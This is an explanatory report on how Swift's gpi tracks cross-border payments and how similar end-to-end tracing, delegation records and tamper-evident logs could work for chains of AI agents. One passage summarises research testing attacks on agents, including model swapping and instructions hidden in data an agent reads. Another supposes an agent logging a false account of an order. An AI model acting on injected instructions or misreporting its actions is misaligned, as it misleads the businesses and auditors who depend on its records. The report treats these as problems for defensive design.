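In 2018 Swift was exploring a check in which the sending bank would verify the recipient's account before sending the payment. This could prevent payments to wrong account numbers, but it would be less effective against a thief with a genuine account unless the bank also checked that the name on the payment matched the account.

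### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, about a year before gpi started, hackers used Bangladesh Bank's access to Swift to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). Reuters (2016) reported that the New York Fed initially rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the proper formatting. The hackers resubmitted them, and the New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million.

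The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the hackers misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in a $20 million payment meant for a foundation in Sri Lanka. Deutsche Bank, which was an intermediary, and a Sri Lankan bank queried the payment with Bangladesh Bank, so it was cancelled and the money was returned. The other $81 million went to four accounts in false names at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila.

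| Date | The money in Manila | Attempts to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | The New York Fed clears the four payments | None |
| Friday 5 February | $22.7 million leaves one account | None |
| The weekend | The rest stays at RCBC | Bangladesh Bank tries to cancel the payments |
| Monday 8 February, a Philippine holiday | The rest stays at RCBC | Late in the day, Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC over Swift to freeze the accounts |
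| Tuesday 9 February | Nearly $58 million leaves in the morning | In the evening, RCBC reports that it has frozen the accounts, with $68,305 left |

RCBC officials told the Philippine Senate that Bangladesh Bank had formatted the messages wrongly and had not marked them as urgent, so they sat among other unread messages for most of Tuesday. According to The Daily Star, a later report on the theft accused RCBC of paying out despite the requests.

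Stop and recall would not have kept out the hackers, who were sending orders in Bangladesh Bank's name. A UETR identifies a payment but doesn't show whether the account holder ordered it.

The network block would probably not have helped either. Bangladesh Bank alleged that the money passed through four US correspondent banks on its way to Manila, according to a summary by the law firm Milbank (2020). Swift might have been able to block it there, but only if somebody had noticed the theft before the payments reached RCBC. By Friday afternoon, a customer was already withdrawing the money.

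Bangladesh Bank also had trouble sending a stop request because its Swift system was down. It sent the New York Fed four emails and a fax, but could not send stop messages over Swift until two days later, according to Financial Advisor. With gpi, it would still have needed a working connection to the Tracker.

The procedure could have made the biggest difference on Tuesday morning. A request through the Tracker would have reached RCBC in a standard format, with the reason in a fixed field, so software could have picked it out from the other messages. If RCBC had acted on the request when the bank opened, it might have saved the $58 million, about 70% of what went to Manila.

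But the 2018 rules would not have required RCBC to act that quickly. The request arrived on a holiday, and RCBC answered on the evening of the next working day. That would probably have met the deadline for a first response, even though almost all the money had gone.

It is also unclear whether RCBC could legally have frozen the money that morning. The Daily Star says Philippine law did not allow this until someone had brought a criminal case, yet it also reports that RCBC froze the accounts that evening. RCBC officials blamed the branch manager for letting customers open accounts under false names, while she said she had followed orders from her superiors. If anyone inside a bank is helping the thieves, a faster request to stop the payment may achieve little.

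Bangladesh Bank was still trying to recover the money in court eight years later. In February 2024 a New York appeals court dismissed three of its claims but let the case against RCBC proceed, according to Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024).

The Sri Lankan payment had a better outcome because someone noticed a spelling mistake and banks questioned the payment before the money was gone. They did not need a shared reference or a network block to do this.

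### How often does it work?

Swift's public description of its stop and recall service, *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly*, says that banks can act "before it's too late" but gives no success rate. It reports that more than 100 institutions use the service, which is surprisingly few given that Swift required all gpi members to support stop and recall from November 2018. The figure may be old, or it may count only banks that send requests.

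A useful success rate would separate payments that banks stopped before the recipient was credited from those they recalled afterwards. It would also show how much money came back, since a bank can answer every request on time without returning any. Without such figures, stop and recall can be judged only by its design. It should work better than chasing a payment from bank to bank, but it has little effect once the money has left the recipient's account.

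### Payment investigations today

Most problem payments involve something other than theft, such as an account number that doesn't match the name or a sanctions check for which a bank needs more information. RedCompass Labs describes a typical bank where 2% to 5% of cross-border payments end up in a queue for such reasons. It estimates that an average case takes five to ten manual steps, and that an enquiry passed along a chain of banks can take one to eight days. Finextra reported that Swift puts the cost to banks at more than $1.6 billion a year.

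Swift now offers a service for these cases, Case Management, which combines stop and recall with the Case Orchestrator, a system for routing enquiries. A bank sends its question to the Tracker in a structured message, camt.110, the Tracker forwards it to the bank best placed to answer, and the reply comes back as a camt.111. With this service, the grocer's bank in the earlier example of the missing payment to Cologne could have reached the German bank without first asking Bank of America to search its records.

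Swift's *Case Management* describes a service that can answer some questions automatically from the Tracker's data and sends reminders to banks that haven't replied. More than 200 banks use it. Unlike Swift's earlier service for investigations, it is also open to banks outside gpi.

Banks can still send cancellation requests directly to each other. Swift planned to end this in November 2027 by making all institutions use stop and recall. It also planned to extend the procedure to transfers that banks make on their own account and to covering payments. That timetable is now uncertain because in August Swift (2026) postponed all the payments changes in its 2026 standards release. The release would also have required banks to put postal addresses into structured fields, and many were not ready.

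RedCompass Labs reports that, under the revised plan, every institution must be able to receive an enquiry sent through Case Management from 12 June 2027. A bank that hasn't joined will get the enquiry with an old-style text message embedded in it. If that bank no longer has the payment, it will have to forward the enquiry to the next bank and relay the answer. The changes to stop and recall have no date. Swift is reconsidering the November 2027 deadline and plans to confirm the contents of that year's release on 18 December 2026.

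## Did tracking make payments faster, and where does the view end?

Payments over Swift now move quickly between banks, and Swift describes gpi as one of the reasons. It is hard to tell how much of the speed is due to tracking, because before gpi banks kept no shared record of when a payment reached the customer's account. The Tracker's data show much more clearly where payments wait, which is usually at the beneficiary bank.

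### Twenty million payments

Nilsson and colleagues published the main study of these data through the CPMI in February 2022, covering gpi payments from September and October 2020. They included every payment that crossed a border, went from one banking group to another and had a confirmation of credit, except euro payments within the euro area. That gave them about 20 million payments involving 141 countries and territories, or 48% of Swift's cross-border payments by number and 56% by value.

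The measured payments took a median of 1 hour 38 minutes from the originating bank's instruction to the credit in the customer's account. The mean was 8 hours 36 minutes, more than five times as long.

A few very slow payments can produce a gap like this. Suppose five payments take 2 minutes, 10 minutes, 1 hour 38 minutes, 5 hours 10 minutes and 36 hours. The median is the middle one, 1 hour 38 minutes. The mean is the total of 43 hours divided by five, or 8 hours 36 minutes. If the slowest payment took 6 hours instead of 36, the mean would fall to 2 hours 36 minutes, but the median would stay the same.

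In the real data, slow payments were concentrated in certain regions. The median payment took under 15 minutes to reach North America and parts of Europe, but over 22 hours to reach North Africa and Southern and Central Asia. On several of the slowest routes, the median was more than two days.

Many customers waited longer than these figures suggest, because Nilsson and colleagues left out nights, weekends and public holidays when they measured the time a payment spent at the beneficiary bank. Suppose a bank opens from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, receives a payment at 17:00 on Friday and credits it at 10:00 on Monday. By this measure the bank took two hours, although its customer waited 65. The researchers excluded closed hours to measure how long banks took to do the work, and they reached the same conclusions when they counted every hour.

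### Which banks were slow

Intermediary banks passed on 78% of payments in under five minutes, but beneficiary banks credited only 33% of payments that quickly. End to end, 25% of payments took five minutes or less.

Even if every intermediary had forwarded its payments instantly, at most 33% of payments could have reached the customer within five minutes, because the beneficiary banks would have been as slow as before. If the beneficiary banks had credited payments instantly, the share could have risen to about 78%.

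Payments spent almost eight hours on average at the beneficiary bank. Each additional intermediary added less time than that, even in the rare chains with three or more. The distance between time zones made no measurable difference, but payments sent from east to west were nearly 30 minutes faster on average than those going the other way, perhaps because they were less likely to arrive at night. The size of a payment had no clear effect.

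### Why payments wait at the last bank

Payments tended to take longer in countries with capital controls, which are government restrictions on moving money across borders. These controls may require a beneficiary bank to collect documents from its customer and report the payment before releasing the money. Nilsson and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 for how widely each country restricted incoming money. This score alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in how long beneficiary banks took.

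But countries with strict controls also tend to be poorer, and national income per person on its own accounted for 22%. When the researchers combined the controls score with an overlapping variable, such as income, the score added as little as 1.4 percentage points. It is easy to see how controls would slow payments, and they probably do, but the study can't show by how much. It also covers only two months. Nilsson and colleagues suggest separating the causes by following payment times in countries that tighten or loosen their controls.

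Banks that were offline for more of the day were slower too. The measure of processing time leaves out nights and weekends, so short opening hours can explain only part of this. These banks were also more likely to process payments in batches at set times. If a bank runs batches at noon and 17:00, a payment that arrives at 12:05 waits almost five hours while the bank is open.

Swift later asked banks and national authorities about the causes. In the 2025 edition of *Spotlight on Speed*, it ranked them in this order:

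1. rules that require banks to report what payments are for
2. currency controls and other national risk controls
3. the lack of payment systems that work around the clock, both nationally and inside banks
4. manual work, including checks that go beyond what regulators require

Many governments collect statistics on why money enters the country, so they require banks to report the purpose of payments above a certain size. Few countries accept a purpose stated by the payer in the payment message. Most want the information from someone inside the country, so the beneficiary bank asks its customer. It often holds the payment until the customer replies, because it doubts that the customer will answer once the money has arrived.

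That delay is partly the bank's choice. Swift found that regulators had not intended it and might not know about it. Where the law allows, a bank could credit the customer first and ask afterwards, or regulators could accept the payer's answer. The bank has less choice under currency controls because it typically needs official approval, which can take a day or two.

Sanctions and money-laundering checks seem to delay payments less than people commonly believe. According to Swift, they usually take seconds or minutes because banks have spent heavily on automating them, and only a small share of payments need a closer look.

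The ranking calls for some caution because Swift gives no figure for how much delay each cause produces. The order, with government rules first and the banks' own manual work last, also suits the banks that own Swift. But the ranking is consistent with the CPMI study on the importance of controls and batch processing, and with Swift's example of South African banks, which had to contact the recipient about every payment.

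Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026) expands the list to five causes, which now include inconsistent use of data standards. Swift stresses that new payment technology will not remove these delays, because a payment that arrives by another route can face the same checks. Swift has a commercial interest in that argument too, since stablecoins are among the competing routes. Still, a bank that needs to ask its customer about a payment must do so whichever network delivered it.

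### Did the gpi rules speed payments up?

Nilsson and colleagues found that extra intermediaries had a small effect, and concluded from this that gpi's same-day rule "increases payment speed". Their data can't establish this because every payment in the sample went through gpi, so they had no payments without the rule for comparison.

Another explanation in the study is that, in most cases, the intermediaries were global correspondent banks that had streamlined and automated their work. These banks handle so many payments that they would have had good reason to automate even without gpi.

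Beneficiary banks had also accepted the same-day rule, yet the median payment on some routes still took more than two days. The rule may have helped on those routes, but it was not enough to overcome the local obstacles. The gpi scorecard also put little pressure on these banks, because Swift counted a prompt report of a delay as a success.

The sample probably makes gpi look faster than it was. It includes only payments that a bank confirmed as credited, so it leaves out those that were rejected or still stuck. Swift had also not yet made confirmations compulsory, and a bank that enters them by hand, or forgets them, may well credit its customers by hand too. If the slowest banks were the least likely to confirm payments, the true median was longer than 1 hour 38 minutes.

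Swift supplied the study's data and employed one of its four authors, but this is a smaller problem than the missing comparison. The article describes gpi payments that took days, which a marketing paper would more likely have left out. But its favourable sentence about the same-day rule has the least support.

A fairer test would follow the same routes before and after their banks joined gpi, and compare them with routes whose banks had not yet joined. Swift could have done this for the in-flight leg, because non-members have had to pass on the UETR since November 2018. Even then, the banks that joined first may already have been improving their systems. Neither the CPMI study nor the 2024 and 2025 editions of *Spotlight on Speed* make this comparison.

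Comparing figures from different years can be misleading, because a change in the mix of payments can hide an improvement or look like one. By Swift's 2019 figures, banks credited half of gpi payments within 30 minutes, but the median in the CPMI study a year later was more than three times as long. Gpi is unlikely to have slowed that much in a year. The later sample left out euro payments within the euro area, which are probably among the quickest, and many smaller banks may have joined gpi in the meantime.

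Payments are probably faster than they were before 2017. Bankers from that time describe delays of several days as fairly common, and today most payments reach the beneficiary bank in minutes. In the same years, though, banks automated their checks, countries built instant payment systems, and competitors put pressure on prices and speed. Tracking may have contributed by exposing slow banks to their partners, but nobody has shown how much.

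There is even less evidence about enquiries. Swift tells banks that real-time visibility "reduces enquiries", but gives no number. The claim is plausible, because an employee who can look up a payment doesn't have to write to other banks to find it. But tracking could also prompt enquiries, for example when a customer sees a hold they wouldn't have noticed before. A bank could test this by comparing the number of enquiries per thousand payments, and the time each enquiry took, in the year before and the year after it gave customers access to tracking.

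### What the G20 target measures

Swift most recently reported that half of payments reach the beneficiary bank within 40 seconds. It compared this figure with the G20's target for 2027, and Business Standard's *Swift flags domestic payment delays as cross-border transfers get faster* (2026) repeated the claim that the industry was ahead of the target. IT Finanzmagazin correctly objected that Swift was comparing two different journeys.

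According to Treasury Today, the target is for 75% of payments to be available to the recipient within an hour of initiation, and the rest within one business day. The 40-second figure covers only the time until the beneficiary bank receives the payment, before it starts the checks that cause most of the delay. In countries where that bank takes a median of about an hour to make the money available, roughly half of payments would miss the one-hour limit even if they reached the bank instantly.

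The 40 seconds also don't combine easily with Swift's well-known figure that the last mile takes up 80% of the average journey. If the 40 seconds were the remaining 20%, the whole journey would take 200 seconds. In a country where the last mile takes an hour, 40 seconds is only about 1% of the journey. The 40 seconds is the time a typical payment spends in flight, while the average also includes payments that spent hours or days on the way.

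The official figures come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and monitors the G20's targets. It published its latest indicators on 16 November 2026, and *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports them in detail. The table compares the figures.

| What the figure covers | Where the clock stops | Result |
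|---|---|---|
| All payments over Swift, 2026 | The beneficiary bank receives the payment | 50% within 40 seconds, 75% within 10 minutes |
| All payments over Swift, 2024 | The bank credits the customer | 43% within an hour |
| Large payments, 2026 | The bank credits the recipient | 57% within an hour |
| Retail payment services, 2026 | The delivery time stated to the customer beforehand | 32.9% of services promise an hour or less |
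| Remittance services, 2026 | The recipient can use the money | 60% of services within an hour |
| G20 target for 2027 | The recipient can use the money | 75% within an hour |

For large payments, which the FSB defines as $100,000 or more, the share credited within an hour rose from 53.8% in 2023 to 57% in 2026. At that pace it would take about 17 more years to reach 75%. The share credited within one business day rose from 92.7% to 93.9%, so most payments that take longer than an hour still arrive within a business day.

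The figures for retail payments, those made by consumers and businesses, got worse. The share of services promising delivery within an hour fell from 34.2% to 32.9%, and the share promising it within a business day fell from 74% to 59.8%. But these are the times providers state before a customer pays, so a company that starts giving more cautious estimates would look slower even if its payments took as long as before.

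Payment speed still depends heavily on the destination. Banks in North America credited 74.2% of large payments within an hour, compared with 28.8% in Asia-Pacific and 26% in Africa.

Swift attributed the recent gain in large payments to better data since the move to ISO 20022 in November 2025, new infrastructure and less manual work, according to 日本時事新聞. It did not mention tracking, which most banks had already been using for years by 2023 and which would therefore be a poor explanation for a change since then. The time payments take to reach the beneficiary bank has hardly changed lately. Three quarters were already arriving there within ten minutes in early 2025. Before that, the share arriving within an hour had edged up from 89%, in figures carried by Electronic Payments International, to 90% in 2024.

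The G20 is likely to miss its target. The FSB's *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) called satisfactory global improvement by 2027 unlikely. FSB chair Andrew Bailey said in 2026 that "we are far from reaching the targets", FXC Intelligence reported. The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) now focuses on what individual countries do.

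Swift's figures for 2024 show why. That year's edition of *Spotlight on Speed* tracked the same payments to two points, and reported that 90% reached the beneficiary bank within an hour and 43% reached the customer's account. After an hour, then, 47% were at the beneficiary bank and 10% were still on their way there. If Swift and the intermediaries had delivered that last 10% instantly, and the beneficiary banks had credited those payments at once, 53% would have reached customers within the hour. If the beneficiary banks had instead credited every payment on arrival, the figure would have been 90%, well above the target.

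Tracking shows where payments are delayed, which is a stronger argument for it than any of the evidence on speed. The Tracker's records show that 86% of payments go directly or through a single intermediary, and that most late payments have already reached their last bank. In 2015, people usually blamed Swift's network and long chains of intermediaries, and a start-up could promise to fix payments by replacing both. Governments and banks can now use the records to decide what to fix. Tracking is just as useful to an importer with a missing payment, because it shows which bank to ask.

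Tracking alone does not fix delays. Nilsson and colleagues had already used 2020 data to find where payments were delayed, but more than half of payments still took longer than an hour in 2024.

### What the record leaves out

The Tracker measures time from when the originating bank sends the first message. Suppose an importer orders a payment at 9:00 on Monday, but its bank spends a day checking the documents before sending the instruction at 11:00 on Tuesday. The record leaves out the 26 hours the importer has already waited. Swift acknowledged in 2025 that requirements in the sending country might cause significant delays that it could not measure. Swift also supplies the data for the FSB's indicator on large payments, so the indicator probably misses the same hours, although the G20's target counts from initiation.

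At the receiving end, the Tracker still can't follow payments through domestic systems that don't carry the UETR, unless the beneficiary bank reports the credit. Swift's November 2026 report called for end-to-end tracking across domestic systems and recommended that the destination country's instant payment system handle the domestic part of an international payment. Some countries already do both.

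Part of the last-mile delay may be a delay in reporting, particularly in countries where banks work in batches. Swift's 2024 figures show some countries with middling speeds, and Swift could not always tell whether their banks were slow to credit customers or slow to update the Tracker. Nilsson and colleagues also could not test whether currency conversion at the beneficiary bank slowed payments down, because they could identify only the payments that an intermediary had converted.

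Swift's figures also cover only Swift's traffic, which is mostly payments by companies and financial institutions. Many consumers send money through card networks or money transfer companies instead, so a worker who sends $200 home every month may never appear in the Tracker. The speed of corporate payments is a poor guide to how long that transfer takes. Swift's data also cannot show whether people have switched providers because their bank was slow.

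The largest gap in the Tracker's data is the reason for a delay. For the last mile, the Tracker may record only when a payment arrived and when the bank credited it. If the bank reports a hold, the status code can show that the bank is waiting for documents. It does not show whether the law requires them, whether the bank asked for them out of caution, or whether the customer has already sent them and the bank has not looked at them. In 2024 Swift wrote that it had no overview of the precise reasons for differences in speed between countries. It knew from its own records which countries were slow, but it learned about the purpose-of-payment rules by talking to banks and authorities there.

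## How would an end-to-end reference work in a chain of AI agents?

A bank can learn a lot from a payment's status alone, because every payment is meant to move a sum of money to a known account. AI agents do much more varied jobs. An agent may compare prices, ask other agents for quotes, drop a supplier and place an order, and the person who gave it the job may not have foreseen any of those steps. An end-to-end reference for agents would therefore have to link more kinds of records than the UETR does. The software industry already has a standard for much of that linking.

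There seems to be no published comparison of gpi with the tracing of AI agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) mentions both, but only in a scenario where an agent sends 841 payments through gpi and logs their UETRs. Nobody has tested the comparison in this report in practice.

### One code for the task and one for each step

A large website consists of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. When a customer presses "buy", dozens of services may each do part of the work. Engineers follow the task with a trace identifier, a code that the first service creates and every service passes on with its own requests. The engineers later use the code to join the services' records.

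The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for passing on these codes. Under W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), each request includes a line like this one:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole task. The 16 after that identify the step the sender is working on, and the last two show whether the sender may have recorded it.

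A service that receives this line keeps the trace identifier but replaces the step code with its own before sending requests to other services. It records both its own step code and the one it received, which identifies the parent step that requested the work. Engineers can then collect every record with the same trace identifier and link each one to its parent.

The trace identifier closely resembles the UETR. Both have 32 hexadecimal digits, and W3C recommends choosing the trace identifier at random, as the UETR is. The UETR has no code for individual steps, but gpi hardly needs one because a payment mostly follows a single line of banks, so the Tracker can order the steps from the messages.

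W3C's rules are looser than Swift's. Swift rejects payment messages without a UETR, and banks must pass the UETR on. Under W3C's rules, a service that receives a request without a trace identifier creates a new one. Services may also restart a trace for privacy reasons, for example when they exchange login requests with outside services. A trace is therefore most likely to break between organisations, where shared observability matters most.

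Many tracing tools also record only a sample of tasks, such as one in 100, because recording everything is expensive. The last two digits of the line signal that the next service should record the same tasks, but it can ignore them. If six companies each recorded their own random one per cent, all six would have records of the same task about once in a trillion tasks. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but it is little use in a dispute about one order.

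The next version of the standard may help a little. According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), it is meant to let both requests and replies carry trace information. A company that restarted a trace could then choose to tell the sender its new code.

### An order for 500 chairs

Suppose a hotel chain's agent asks a broker's agent for 500 garden chairs with lead-free paint. The broker's agent asks three suppliers' agents for quotes, then goes back to Supplier B with the order. B makes chairs but doesn't paint them, so its agent orders the painting from a subcontractor. Numbers stand in for the step codes here:

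```
1  Hotel chain: asks for 500 chairs with lead-free paint
└─ 2  Broker: takes the job
   ├─ 3  Supplier A: quotes €31,000
   ├─ 4  Supplier B: quotes €28,000
   ├─ 5  Supplier C: declines
   └─ 6  Supplier B: accepts the order
      └─ 7  Subcontractor: accepts the painting
```

All seven records have the same trace identifier. From that alone, the hotel chain would know only that the records are related and roughly what order they came in. The parent codes show that the painting belongs to B's order, not its earlier quote. If B had ordered the painting before anyone had bought the chairs, the painting record's parent would be step 4, and B might have to pay for the mistake.

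Now suppose the chairs arrive with lead paint, and the broker has deleted its records. The hotel chain dealt only with the broker, so it doesn't know who else to ask. It finds B's name on the boxes, and B identifies the subcontractor. B's and the subcontractor's records both contain the right trace identifier, and both of B's steps list step 2 as their parent.

The hotel chain can infer that step 2 was the broker's, but it can no longer establish several things:

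- **What the broker's agent ordered.** B's record may show an order that didn't mention lead-free paint. The hotel chain has only B's word for this, and the broker can say that B's agent left it out.
- **How many suppliers it asked.** B's records don't mention A or C. There could have been ten others.
- **Why it chose B.** The reason may have been the price, or a commission.
- **Whether step 2 really followed from step 1.** Only the broker's record named step 1 as its parent. The shared trace identifier suggests the link, but anyone who has seen that code can copy it.

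A missing report usually does less damage in a payment chain than in a chain of AI agents, because the originating bank can sometimes work out an undisclosed fee from the amounts. The hotel chain can't work out what the broker's agent did by subtracting one record from another.

An operator can also break the trace without losing any records. If B's software doesn't copy the trace identifier into the painting order, the subcontractor's software starts a new trace and step 7 looks like an unrelated job. The subcontractor still paints the chairs, so nobody notices the break.

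Such breaks are common even inside one company. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found breaks in 673 of the 1,133 services checked at a large video platform. They are hard to diagnose because some work, such as scheduled maintenance, has no parent. Of 1,088 parentless calls examined, about 16% had lost their trace, while 53% had no user's request behind them or were separate on purpose. Engineers needed a median of 90 minutes to repair one break by hand.

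Dang and colleagues built an AI system that replays requests, tracks which calls follow, and repairs the code where the trace was lost. Over 112 days, the share of calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20% to just under 9%. But the engineers had access to the code of all these services, while the hotel chain can't inspect or repair B's software.

Copying the code everywhere would also be wrong. Suppose the subcontractor buys one batch of paint for B's chairs and for tables ordered by two other customers. The paint order then belongs to three tasks, so it has no single parent and doesn't fit into a tree. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, allows extra links between records for connections that the calls alone don't capture.

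### What do "authorised" and "done" mean?

When a bank reports ACCC, every other bank knows that the customer's account has been credited, but if B's agent reports that the chairs are "done", B might have accepted the order, made the chairs or shipped them. Furniture makers could agree on a list of states, but an agent booking a lorry couldn't use it.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system that treats "done" as a claim and accepts an agent's work only after checking the evidence the agent supplies. For the chairs, the evidence might be a delivery note signed by the hotel. With this approach, the two companies don't need a single definition of "done", but they still have to agree on what counts as evidence.

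"Authorised" is harder because a trace shows which step led to which, but not who gave permission. The hotel chain may have allowed the broker's agent to collect quotes but not to buy anything, and the tree would look the same if it had allowed both.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. In their example, one agent works under two delegations (grants of permission to an agent) at the same time, and the log shows six actions in two traces. Dividing the actions between the delegations by trace fits the log exactly, but so does dividing them by the tool the agent used.

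The proof extends this to any log of two or more actions that doesn't record delegations. The actions can be divided between two delegations in different ways, and the log is identical each time, so nobody can tell from it which division is right. Software therefore has to record the delegation when the agent acts, because investigators can't reliably work it out later.

Mishra and Sharad give each delegation its own code and, when one agent passes part of a job to another, link the new delegation to its parent. *AOS* also distinguishes traces from delegations, since one delegation can produce several traces.

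In simulations, grouping actions by trace identifier recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when the agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it often retried. In a third workflow, the median was 100%, because each delegation happened to produce a single trace. The researchers designed the workflows to cause problems, so the low figures show how badly trace identifiers can fail, but not how often they do. Their own system was certain to recover every action it covered, because it had already recorded the delegation.

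Their software also handles actions that have no delegation code. Perhaps nobody authorised such an action, or perhaps its code was lost. The software marks it as "unknown" so that investigators don't mistake a gap in the records for a lack of permission.

### Who acted?

Like a UETR, a trace identifier doesn't show who is behind a request. But banks deal with each other over a network that admits only known institutions. Agents may meet on the open internet, where, as W3C warns, an attacker can forge trace identifiers.

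*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which nothing connects the last action to the person who authorised the task, even though every agent has a valid identity. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

Some proposals start with better identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. GLEIF (2026), which oversees a global system of company identifiers, wants agents to carry proof of their mandate.

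*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) goes further by checking agents before accepting their requests. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange the keys they need to verify them. The hotel chain's agent signs its request to the broker's agent, and the broker's software checks the signature and the certificate. ATI also checks whether agents are running their approved model, tools and instructions. The broker's software then applies rules to each action, such as allowing an outside agent to read the broker's records but not change them, and writes every allowed action to a signed log.

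The researchers simulated eight organisations and tried 14 kinds of attack, using two of the organisations and five AI models. Without ATI, 43% of the attempts failed because the models sometimes refused. With all the checks on, 84% failed, though this figure includes some results that the researchers inferred from how the checks work. For the 11 kinds of attack they measured at every stage, the failure rate rose from 40% to 80%.

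In tests, ATI caught every attempt to swap an agent's model for another, an attack that always succeeded without it. It made no difference to attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and about half of those still worked. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it. The agents ran on small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current models might refuse more of the attacks even without ATI.

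These figures measure how well ATI blocks attacks and are little evidence of how well it supports tracing. ATI's log doesn't yet record who delegated to whom, so nobody could use it to draw the tree for the chairs. The simulated organisations also wrote to one shared log, whereas in a real deployment each would keep its own. The experiment did not test whether anyone could join separate logs afterwards.

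### Logs that an operator can't quietly rewrite

Most records about agents would require trusting the operator, just as a payment confirmation requires trusting the beneficiary bank. Even on a single computer, according to *ExecWeave* (2026), a program's own trace does not independently establish that an action had its effect. *ExecWeave* adds a separate observer in the operating system, but B is unlikely to let its customers install one on its machines.

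Signed logs only make it hard for an operator to change its account of events later. ATI and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) both use a chain of hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that Swift used to detect changes in remittance text.

Suppose the broker's log has three entries, recording that the broker received the hotel chain's request, asked B for a quote, and ordered from B. Each entry after the first includes a hash of the one before it. If the broker later edits the first entry, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the second.

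Because nothing follows the third entry, the broker can delete it without leaving a mismatch. ATI failed to detect deletions of this kind. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places, the chain alone didn't reveal changes to the last entry. The broker could also rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash.

Agent Flight Recorder prevents this by publishing a hash at regular intervals:

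1. The software takes the hashes of 100 entries and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left.
2. It combines that hash with the one from the previous batch, so that a missing batch would show.
3. It publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can change.

To prove that an entry is genuine, the broker discloses it along with seven other hashes from its batch. Anyone can then combine them and compare the result with the published hash. The published hash alone reveals nothing about the entry. The broker can still rewrite entries not yet covered by a published hash, which at one entry per second means roughly the last 100 seconds of entries.

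The design also links logs in different companies. When B's agent accepts the order, its entry includes the hash of the broker's entry for that order. Unlike an ordinary step code, the hash depends on the entry's contents, so the broker can't later substitute an order that mentions lead-free paint undetected. If the broker deletes its entry, however, B can't recover the contents from the hash.

In the tests, the combined hashes exposed every edit, deletion and change of order, but only publishing hashes exposed an operator that kept two conflicting versions of its log. Cost and recording time shouldn't be much of an obstacle, because publishing hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain and recording an entry took a median of about 48 millionths of a second.

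It is less clear how often companies would need the blockchain. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues staged a dispute between two organisations over whether an action was authorised, and ordinary logs were enough to settle it. Publishing to the blockchain also let an outsider check the answer without trusting either side's records, which matters mainly when the two companies haven't agreed on a neutral party in advance.

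None of this guarantees that the log is accurate or complete. If B's agent writes that it ordered lead-free paint when it ordered the usual kind, the chain will preserve the false statement. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The best check on B's record of the painting order is the subcontractor's record of the same order, provided the two companies aren't colluding.

### Recording what the agents agreed

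The dispute over the chairs depends on what the order said about paint, so a list of statuses would not settle it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent makes a payment, an institution needs evidence of the agent's mandate, its budget, the other party, the policy the agent followed and how the payment matches the books. A confirmation of credit does not provide the first four.

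Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields for each action:

| Field | For B's painting order |
|---|---|
| Intent | The order B's agent proposed |
| Policy check | The spending rule B's software applied |
| Human approval | The manager who approved it, if any |
| Execution | The order as sent |
| Effects | The subcontractor's reply |
| Context | The documents the agent had used |
| Code | The version of the agent and its tools |
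| Delegation | The broker's agent, its log entry and the authority it passed on |

The researchers left out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and may be confidential. Separate fields make searching easier. In one staged failure, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. However, a plain text log is a weak baseline, and the researchers chose the questions themselves.

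Content can also disappear when one agent summarises another's work. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns that a coordinating agent must keep the full details of who acted and under whose authority. If the broker's agent tells the hotel chain only that "the chairs are on order", the hotel chain can't tell whether B's agent promised lead-free paint. For cases where only the finished document survives, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes hiding a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor with the right keys can work out which agent wrote which part.

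Records are riskier to share when they contain more detail. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, expect records of agents' decisions to include prompts and retrieved documents, and call for redaction and limits on how long operators keep the records. ATI protects the details by storing only hashes of them, but B would have to produce the original order before anyone could read the part about paint.

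Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key. B could let an auditor read three entries and keep the other 997 encrypted. This works only if B cooperates. An auditor who obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

### One live record or many logs?

In both ATI and Agent Flight Recorder, each operator controls its own log, whereas the Tracker is a single live record.

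| | Separate logs, joined later | One live record |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a delayed job | Ask one operator after another | Look it up |
| Noticing a missing report | Only when somebody investigates | At once, if the record keeper knows a report is due |
| Business secrets | Each operator keeps its own | The record keeper holds some of them |
| A breach or legal demand | Exposes one operator's records | Can expose everyone's |
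| Tampering | Each operator can try, though published hashes would expose it | The record keeper can try, so everyone has to trust it |

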